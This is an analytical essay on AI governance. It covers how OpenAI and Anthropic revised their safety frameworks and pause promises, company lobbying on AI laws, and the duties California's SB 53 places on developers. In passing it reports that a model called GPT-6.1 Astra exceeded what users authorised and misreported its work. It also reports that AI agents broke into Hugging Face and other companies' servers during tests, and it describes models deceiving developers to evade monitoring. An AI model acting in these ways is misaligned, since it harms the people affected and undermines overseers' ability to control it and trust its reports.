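A framework can nevertheless influence what a company does. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that a coming model, Astra, had performed so well in early tests that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model at that level can find unknown weaknesses in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human help. Although OpenAI had not made a final determination, it paused any work with Astra that did not meet tighter security requirements and planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before release. Thresholds are meant to prompt such precautions before a danger is proven, because a company that waits for proof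 may act too late.

The same month, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds in it, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company described the changes to its practices as a tightening, and its pauses support that description, but this is also when a company that wanted looser rules would benefit most from rewriting them.

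### Exceptions for what rivals do

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework already allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and satisfy itself that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework had a vaguer caveat that the company's adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

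The argument for such clauses is reasonable. If anyone can already get instructions for a weapon from a competitor's model, one company's refusal to provide them prevents less harm. The careful company loses customers and influence, and the public gains little.

A single careless competitor can void a promise of this kind. Suppose a company has five rivals, and each has a 20% chance of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards in the next year. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does so is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The promise would have about a 67% chance of becoming void within the year, even though each rival would probably behave well. If the rivals have similar clauses, the first careless release would also free the others from their promises.

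OpenAI's conditions limit the damage, because the company would have to announce that it was using the exception and could only partly relax its safeguards. But OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival's safeguards were comparable, and as the White House study found, outsiders often cannot tell how well a company protects its models. The Seoul promise not to develop or deploy an intolerably dangerous model has no exception for what competitors do.

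### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had gone further than most companies. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 divided models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter protections at each level. The policy required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the models improved faster than the protections, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

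Anthropic first dropped a smaller promise in the same document, which was to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3 so that it would always know what the next danger looked like. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the policy still had no full definition of ASL-4. Anthropic answered that the 2023 policy was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that the current version included capability thresholds for ASL-4. That version lacked the detailed tests for early warning signs that Anthropic had originally promised.

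Anthropic had disclosed that change in a marked-up PDF linked from its page of past versions, but the summary on that page didn't mention it. A regulator trying to hold the company to its commitments would have had to compare the documents line by line, and do so again for each new version. METR's *Published company policies* shows that by November 2026 the policy had gone through nine versions in a little over three years, five of them in 2026.

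The largest change came with Version 3.0 in February 2026, which removed the promise to pause. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, Anthropic would no longer stop developing a model it classified as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the change as replacing a binary trigger with more flexible responses.

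Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone could make the world less safe. It argued that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also blamed the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal regulation.

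Anthropic had hoped that its safety policy would encourage competitors to adopt similar ones and eventually shape the law, and both had happened to some extent. But the policy had not produced agreement about how dangerous particular models were, and governments had moved slowly. Holden Karnofsky, who joined the company after it made the original commitments, argued that specific promises had been a mistake and that ambitious goals would work better.

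The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credited Anthropic with announcing the change before it broke the old rule. But he thought the company had broken promises that others had relied on and made it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other. Expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute complained of a "moving goalpost". The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to stop unilaterally, and it asked Anthropic to reverse its change.

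Anthropic has a serious argument against pausing alone. If its rivals carried on with worse safeguards, the public could face the same dangers with one fewer careful developer. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, so the argument applied then too. Either the company had not thought through the possible consequences of its promise, or it had bet that others would follow and dropped the promise when that looked unlikely. Either way, people who read the 2023 policy as a firm limit had misunderstood how firm it was.

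The new version replaced the promise with more disclosure. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of its plans and regular Risk Reports, with outside reviewers who have no major conflicts of interest. Some of the roadmap's goals are specific. One was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around the model's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that did at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished on 6 October 2026, after comparing the system with bounties run between April and September.

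An outsider can check that Anthropic announced a goal, set a date and reported a result, which is more than a vague promise allows. But Anthropic itself designed the comparison and decided that it had passed. More importantly, a company can meet every goal on its roadmap and still release a model that the 2023 policy would have stopped.

### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, months after both companies had weakened these promises, their models turned out to have broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI responded by slowing parts of its development, which suggests that the promises were not the only thing restraining the companies.

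*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused training efforts and moved resources to safety. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, on models that OpenAI meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. In a post quoted by PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, OpenAI explained that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models improve. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, linked the pause to an existing commitment to step in when capabilities outpaced safety, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a further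 incident on 20 September.

A week later OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, which it had launched only weeks before. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, wrote that the model had failed tests of safety and alignment, including tests of its honesty. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had become less inclined to avoid tasks, but did not reliably stay within what users had authorised or accurately report what it had done. OpenAI set no new release date.

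These faults do not fit neatly into the three categories that OpenAI's April 2025 framework tracks. It listed related problems, such as models that undermine their safeguards, only as subjects for research. OpenAI acted more cautiously than its published thresholds seemed to require, which is encouraging, but it also means that someone who knew the framework and the test results would have struggled to predict the decision.

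On 30 November, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the delay was six weeks and that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models. The company would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on its successors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delay as a proactive step and not a response to a particular safety risk. If so, it is not clear that even the original promise to pause would have required it.

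Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* was much less generous. It said that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or would see the day training began. The 14-day rule exempted safety research, but only Anthropic would decide what counted as safety research and when its safeguards were ready. The article also said the hold on releases covered only some newer models, and pointed out that Anthropic had released updates to its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

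The same article also provides some of the best evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic had disclosed it to prospective investors in a prospectus filed on 26 October, which listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to its business. A company can face legal liability for misleading investors in a prospectus, so Anthropic had more to lose from a false statement there than in Amodei's essay, which mainly contained what readers might like to hear from a safety-minded company. The disclosure doesn't prove that the extra weeks made the model safer, or that Anthropic would have been ready to start in November.

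It is harder to say whether these decisions show that a company is careful, because a careless one might have made some of them to protect its reputation. Customers would soon notice an AI agent that exceeded its instructions and misreported its work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Both companies were also under pressure from the incidents, and the FTC sent its demands for information in October.

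The pauses count against one version of Anthropic's argument from February. Both companies slowed some of their work without waiting for their rivals to agree. As recently as early summer, according to the Future of Life Institute, each had endorsed a slowdown only if several large developers in different countries, including China, stopped together under terms that outsiders could verify. One company could evidently sustain a short pause alone, but it might not be able to sustain a pause of a year. Amodei continued to argue in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable".

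### What a revisable promise is worth

A company that can rewrite its promise will weigh keeping it against changing it. Suppose that weakening a published rule would do a company 20 units of harm through lost trust and bad publicity. If the rule demands a pause that would do 5 units of harm, the company keeps the rule. If the pause would do 100, it changes the rule and accepts the criticism. The promise therefore holds only when keeping it would harm the company less than changing it, and it may well fail when a regulator most needs it. The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, so they are little evidence of whether either company would give up a year's lead if safety required it.

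The promise still has value. Changing a rule is harder for a company when more people notice, and people noticed version 3.0 because Anthropic had once committed itself in plain words. A company with no written policy can lower its standards without anyone finding out. The earlier version is also useful evidence, because it records what the company thought was dangerous before it had a product to sell. A regulator can ask what the company has learned since that makes the same model acceptable.

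The timing of a change also matters. Governments have time to respond if a company changes a rule a year before its models reach the threshold, but almost none if it does so in the week of a release. The Seoul commitments required companies to publish their reasons for a change but not to give advance notice.

Legislators can strengthen such promises by making companies obey whatever policy they publish, as California has done, but the companies still write the policies. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's law alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi took this as a sign that companies will submit one document to satisfy the law and keep another as their real policy. In the essay thezvi was reviewing, Amodei conceded that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete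 solution", and asked Congress to legislate.

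## What companies ask lawmakers for, in public and in private

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for regulation before Amodei did. In May 2023 he told senators that the government should create an agency to license the most powerful AI systems and take the licence away from companies that broke safety standards. Since then, large developers have often said that they welcome regulation. Their letters to lawmakers and their political donations are better evidence of what they want, because they concern specific rules that would bind the company or its rivals.

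### OpenAI in Washington and Brussels

A month after Altman's testimony, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) described documents that TIME had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. In 2022, OpenAI had repeatedly told European officials that the AI Act should not classify its general-purpose systems, such as GPT-3, as "high risk", a label that would have brought strict requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight.

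In a seven-page white paper in September 2022, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. The company asked officials to drop an amendment that would have covered systems whose output people could mistake for human work. It also wanted exemptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions, and permission to make safety updates without waiting for a long official assessment.

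The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment. It also put powerful general-purpose models in a separate category with fewer duties, which OpenAI told TIME it had supported. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for lighter rules too, so the documents don't show how much difference OpenAI made. Some of OpenAI's requests were reasonable, since a company that discovers a dangerous fault in its model should be able to fix it quickly.

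OpenAI's two positions do not strictly contradict each other. The white paper came eight months before Altman's testimony, and the company could have changed its mind in between. A licence for the most powerful systems would also have applied mainly to future models, while the high-risk label would have applied to products OpenAI already offered. But this means that OpenAI was asking for stricter rules where they would burden it less at the time.

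The white paper described OpenAI's safety measures at length and called its approach "industry-leading". Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, complained that the company boasted about these measures but rejected any proposal to make them the legal minimum.

### The letters on SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut a model down, and would have let the state's attorney general sue those that didn't. OpenAI and Anthropic both sent letters about the bill that became public, so readers can compare their responses.

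OpenAI opposed Senator Scott Wiener's bill. In August its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle such risks instead. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise a single provision of the bill. Congress was not close to passing an equivalent, so in practice OpenAI was asking for no binding rules of this kind for the time being.

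In July, Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators dropped a proposed state agency and sharply narrowed the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. It wanted the bill to rely mainly on the threat of liability after a catastrophe instead, with courts considering how good a company's safety plan had been. The legislature made many of these changes. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

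Anthropic told legislators which amendments would change its position on the bill, and it changed its position when they made them. OpenAI offered them nothing to negotiate over in its letter. Critics could still reasonably say that Anthropic weakened the bill and then gave it only lukewarm support.

### The dispute over state laws

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for suggestions for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI complained of 781 AI-related state bills and asked the federal government to shield companies from state laws in exchange for their voluntary cooperation with a federal body on testing and security. Google also asked for federal law to pre-empt, or override, state AI laws. Anthropic asked for tighter controls on chip exports and government testing of models for national security risks, but did not ask for pre-emption in its submission.

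OpenAI had therefore gone from proposing compulsory licences to proposing voluntary cooperation in less than two years. In that time, a new government had taken office that was much less interested in regulating AI.

The House of Representatives then passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a large budget bill. Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push* reported on an op-ed in which Amodei called the ban "far too blunt an instrument". He warned that it would stop states from acting but set no national policy, and proposed a federal transparency standard instead. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

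That summer California was considering SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In August OpenAI wrote to Newsom suggesting that California treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with the US government. Voluntary arrangements could then have replaced duties that California could enforce. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, and Newsom signed it at the end of the month.

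Anthropic already did most of what SB 53 required, so endorsing it committed the company to little extra work. The law would make less careful rivals do the same things. Anthropic might want that because it worried about their models or because it wanted them to bear the same expense, and its endorsement is consistent with either motive.

### Money for candidates

In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a super PAC called Leading the Future with more than $100 million in commitments. A super PAC can spend unlimited amounts on American elections but cannot coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future favours a single national AI policy over separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier AI, and was running for Congress.

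Public First Action supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. It belongs to a network set up by two former members of Congress, Brad Carson and Chris Stewart. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Both figures predate most of the campaign for the November 2026 elections, so the final totals are probably higher.

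Brockman donated personally, so his donation doesn't establish what OpenAI wants as a company. Anthropic donated $20 million in its own name, which is good evidence that it wants the candidates to win but weak evidence of why. A company might give that much because it fears a catastrophe or because it expects regulation to hurt its competitors.

### OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law

On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published a proposal for national rules for the most capable AI models in the United States. It would turn the requirements of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 into federal law and override state laws on the same risks. Companies would have to assess severe risks, publish reports on their safeguards, hire an independent auditor every year and protect staff who raised concerns. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable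 models before their public release.

This goes well beyond what OpenAI wanted in 2025. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) examined whether each provision of the blueprint would work. Her main criticism is that CAISI could recommend changes to a model but could not stop its release. A developer that disagreed would have to publish the findings and its response, but could then release the model anyway.

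CAISI would also have a deadline, and if it didn't finish an evaluation in time, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. More models could therefore be released without a completed evaluation when CAISI was busy. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension in such cases.

OpenAI would deny CAISI a veto so that no single institution acts as gatekeeper. Khan accepts that this concern is legitimate and thinks disclosure and later liability could work for most risks. But neither would undo a biological attack or a loss of control over an AI system.

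The blueprint also leaves important terms undefined, including "severe risk", on which its rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend. Khan compares this with a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks, under which a reportable incident still had no settled definition four years later.

Companies would keep considerable control over what outsiders learned. A developer would write its own safety framework, report on its compliance and decide what to redact as confidential. The auditor would check whether the developer had followed the framework, but not whether the report was complete. To address this, Khan proposes giving a regulator the unredacted version.

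CAISI would work with developers to create its tests for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, and would rely partly on the developers' own measurements. Khan regards this as the industry's most durable source of influence in the plan. A company that helps decide what counts as a dangerous result can shape the law's effect without changing its text.

Timing would matter too. Congress could cancel the state laws on the day a federal bill took effect, but the tests and qualified auditors meant to replace them don't exist yet. Until they did, companies could have fewer enforceable duties than before. OpenAI's plan would relieve it of some existing obligations before it accepted new ones.

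### Anthropic asks for a power to block models

Eight days later Anthropic published its own framework along with an essay by Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In it, he compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who is wise but very slow. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted Trump's executive order on AI to go further and make testing mandatory. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

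According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, qualified outside bodies would run the tests, and a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei compared this to the inspections aircraft must pass before they fly. Developers would also publish a risk report at least every six months and tell the agency about serious security incidents within 15 days.

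In 2024 Anthropic had asked California to narrow the state's power to act before harm occurred, but it now wanted a federal agency to have that power. Amodei explained that the risks had previously been too unclear for precise rules and that Claude Mythos Preview had shown how serious they were. This explanation is plausible, and it means that Anthropic objected to SB 1047 partly because it thought it was too early to act.

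### The proposals after the Hugging Face attack

During a test in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After the attack, in early September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that companies slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. He described three steps: companies would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, democratic governments and companies would agree on standards and limits, and the United States would try to reach an agreement with China.

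Anthropic committed only to giving the evaluators access. Amodei said the other steps needed other companies or governments, and that some forms of coordination between companies were legally difficult. Altman promised the same access at OpenAI. In The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he welcomed a federal framework but said companies need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law to begin. OpenAI had started writing a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe, before training runs it expected to make a model much more capable.

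At the end of November, Amodei outlined a federal law with five parts. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists mandatory risk assessments, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, embedded evaluators, a waiting period before a new model may help build its successors, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before they go further. In passages that thezvi quotes, Amodei also opposes broad pre-emption of state laws and says that obeying the new law should not protect a company from lawsuits.

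Amodei and OpenAI disagree about two of the most important questions in any federal bill. OpenAI's June blueprint would override state frontier safety laws, while Amodei would leave states free to go further than Congress in most areas. The blueprint would also let developers release a model against the evaluator's advice, whereas Amodei would let the government stop the release.

On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people and a requirement to demonstrate adequate safeguards at each new level of capability. It gives no figure for the limits and does not say who would enforce them. The company writes that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control, but the text does not make clear when this promise would require OpenAI to stop.

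OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to measure when a model has reached a new level. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next words probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n).

A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, as if choosing at random among ten words. Better models have lower scores. But the score depends on the text being predicted and on how the model divides it into pieces, so a shared standard would have to specify the test text and how the score is calculated. Outsiders would also need the model's probabilities to check the result. OpenAI says it has decided to publish its progress on this measure, which is the text's most concrete commitment.

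The proposals differ in what they commit the company to do before any law passes:

| Proposal, 2026 | What the law would do | What the company does without a law |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | Require CAISI tests and annual audits; override state laws on the same risks | Duties begin when Congress acts |
| Anthropic's framework, June | Require outside tests; let an agency block models | Duties begin when the rules take effect |
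| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September | Require evaluators; support joint limits on the pace of progress | Admits embedded evaluators |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, November | Add a waiting period and safety thresholds | Waits 14 days; delays its next model by at least six weeks |
| *People must remain in control of the future*, November | Names no law; proposes shared limits and thresholds | Publishes its perplexity over time |

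Anthropic's own waiting period lasts 14 days. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. A company can consistently want a rule for everyone that it won't adopt alone. But the request doesn't show that Anthropic would accept the longer delay, since it will only have to if Congress passes the law.

The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic had kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slowdown. Neither company had promised to stop. Representative Greg Casar wanted to go further than either company, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

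### What interviews can show about capture

Regulatory capture is the shaping of rules or regulators to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the risk of capture is greatest where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. All three conditions apply to frontier AI. Lawmakers who know they lack expertise ask experts, many of whom work for the companies.

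For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how AI companies influence policy in the United States. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying, and ten mentioned influence over academic research, for instance by funding it. Nine mentioned control over the information that reaches policymakers. Seven mentioned the status of people in the industry, which can make officials defer to them, and seven mentioned influence over the media.

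These numbers count the experts who mentioned each channel, not cases of capture. Agenda-setting may come first because companies do it most, or because experts notice it most easily. The researchers interviewed only 17 people, who were not chosen at random, so the difference between fifteen mentions and thirteen means very little. Interviews also cannot establish that a company's influence changed a law, or that the law would otherwise have served the public better. Researchers would need drafts, amendments and records of meetings like those TIME obtained to establish that.

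The experts mainly worried that capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation or too much focus on some goals at the expense of others. People who accuse safety-minded companies of capture often mean that the companies want too much regulation. A regulator who hears the accusation should ask which problem the accuser has in mind, because too little regulation and too much call for opposite remedies.

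### Why a company might warn about its own products

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay that compared AI to a mysterious creature and admitted he was afraid of where it was heading. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to capture regulators. He blamed the company for state laws he thought were damaging start-ups.

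In October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for digital policy, said that warnings from some people in the industry that AI might one day wipe out humanity could be part of the marketing, cash.ch reported. She added that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

Clark presents the warnings as sincere, Sacks sees them as part of a plan to burden rivals, and Virkkunen suspects they are advertising. More than one could be right, because an executive may fear a technology, prefer the regulation that suits his company, and know that frightening stories make the product sound powerful.

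Anthropic's June framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and also either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. It would cover Anthropic but exempt most start-ups. This is evidence against Sacks's version of the theory, which predicts that Anthropic will favour rules that fall more heavily on smaller companies.

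The rules could still give the largest companies an advantage over those that had just crossed the threshold. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 4% of revenue at a company that earned $500 million, but 0.04% at one that earned $50 billion. Khan calls such requirements a tollbooth for start-ups entering the frontier. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video start-up Argil, made a complaint similar to Sacks's. According to Freedom Bunker, he said that rules aimed at laboratories with armies of lawyers would let those laboratories write the rules and keep everyone else out.

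A limit on the pace of AI development could help or hurt the leading company, depending on how it is worded. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A limit that applied to every company's progress could preserve that lead. But Anthropic's waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier. If a law had the same scope, the leader would have to wait while a rival with a weaker model caught up. Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a 90-day wait could use up most of a lead. Legislators can learn more about whom a proposal favours from its scope than from its author's stated motives.

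The timing of the warnings gives some support to the marketing theory. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that Anthropic had already filed a confidential draft for a share sale when Amodei called for a slower pace. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto wrote that some readers took Amodei's essay as advertising for the sale. But the essay also followed the attack on Hugging Face, which might well have prompted a sincere warning at the same time. Amodei had also worked on AI risk since 2016, before he had a company to promote.

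When a company asks for an agency that could block its products, the request is evidence that it wants more than publicity. The evidence is weaker if the law is unlikely to pass, because the company then risks less by asking. Trump had already rejected a slowdown when Amodei made his more detailed proposal in November. Positions on a bill that is close to passing are better evidence, so the letters on SB 1047 and SB 53 deserve more weight than the essays of 2026.

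Virkkunen's test is useful but incomplete. A company could consistently sell a model with safeguards while warning about what that model could do without them, or about a model it has not built yet. Her test catches a company that tells the public its product is dangerous but tells regulators the same product needs no special rules. OpenAI came fairly close to doing this in 2022 and 2023, although it was worried about future systems and defending existing ones.

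The most useful evidence would be what companies request in private while lawmakers are considering a bill. If a company publicly supports a power to block models but asks a committee to remove it, the public support means very little. Outsiders can seldom make this comparison. TIME published OpenAI's white paper nine months after officials received it, and only because European rules on access to documents allowed journalists to request it. The American Freedom of Information Act does not apply to Congress. Federal lobbying reports name the bills a company lobbied on and its total lobbying spending, but they need not say which clauses it wanted to change.

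## California's law on safety frameworks and the first alleged breach

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each company still writes its own framework and can change it, but the state can now seek a fine from a company that violates its framework. In early February the Midas Project, the watchdog that had graded the Seoul signatories, accused OpenAI of violating its framework when it released a new coding model.

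### Which companies and risks the law covers

AGORA's text of *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. A "large" frontier developer also had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Most of the duties fall on these large developers.

The Act addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The Act therefore does not cover a chatbot that encourages one teenager to harm himself, which is a matter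 for other laws.

| Duty under SB 53 | Who must comply | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers | Review every year; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Publish a report on each new model | All frontier developers; large ones must include their risk assessments | By the time of release |
| Send the state a summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose |
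| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | At all times |

The release report can be part of a system card. It must summarise the company's tests for catastrophic risk, their results and how far outsiders were involved. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the Act defines deployment. The term means making a model available to others for use. If the Act had been in force when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, the company would have found it harder to justify publishing its model card three weeks late by calling the release experimental. It might still have relied on an exception for access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model.

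Companies send their summaries of internal risks to California's Office of Emergency Services, so the state learns something about models that a company uses only in-house. The public has no right to see these summaries. Incident reports are also confidential, but the office must publish anonymised totals every year from 2027.

Companies must report four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm. Theft of a frontier model's weights and loss of control over a model count only once they result in death or injury. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

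An AI agent could escape from a test and break into another company's servers, as agents from OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. If nobody is hurt and the damage is modest, the developer has to decide whether the agent deceived it and whether this made a catastrophe materially more likely. The developer could decide in good faith that it had nothing to report. The 15-day deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so it would not have led Anthropic to find its own incidents any sooner.

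### The penalty for misleading the public

The ban on false statements applies beyond the documents that the Act requires. A developer could break it in an interview or a blog post by saying something materially misleading about the catastrophic risks of its models or how it manages them. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks.

The law makes an exception for mistaken statements if the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believed a model was safe, but had never asked whether anyone had tested it, would probably meet only the first condition.

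The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. If the state catches one false statement in ten, as in the earlier example, a $1 million fine deters only lies worth less than $100,000 to the company. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum is 0.2% of revenue, while the EU's 3% limit would allow a fine of $15 million. Several violations could add up to more, but the Act doesn't explain how to count a breach that continues for months.

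The penalty clause also covers only large developers, so it provides no fine for a smaller frontier developer that breaks the law by lying about catastrophic risk.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees can make detection more likely because they may see tests and warnings that a regulator cannot. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing or silencing safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act. This protection applies if employees have reasonable cause to believe what they report, even if they turn out to be wrong.

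If an employee shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can ask a court to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and if she wins, the company may have to pay her legal fees. Large developers must also give safety staff an anonymous way to report concerns internally and send monthly updates to those who do. They must share the reports with directors every quarter, except that a director accused in a report doesn't see it.

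These protections apply to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a problem while working on something else has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The protections cover only disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. They would not have protected the OpenAI whistleblower for telling the Washington Post about rushed tests in 2024.

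If whistleblowers raised the chance of detection from one in ten to one in two, the $1 million penalty would deter lies worth up to $500,000 to the company, rather than $100,000. But the launch of a major model may be worth far more than $500,000.

### A standard that the company writes itself

A framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using models internally. The Act doesn't specify where the thresholds should be or which safeguards are good enough, so the state enforces whatever the developer has written.

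This approach spared legislators from having to settle scientific questions about which tests work, and it lets a company that finds a better test adopt it without waiting for a new law. The state could also start enforcing frameworks quickly, because companies had already written them. In the Act's findings, the legislature recognised that major developers had made frameworks an industry practice, but complained that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

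The disadvantage is that a precise framework creates more legal risk than a vague one. Suppose one company promises not to release a dangerous model until two outside laboratories have tested its safeguards, while another promises only to apply "appropriate" safeguards. Both then release such a model after one outside laboratory has tested its safeguards. The first company has broken its framework and the second probably hasn't, though both gave the public the same protection. The first company therefore has a legal reason to make its next framework vaguer.

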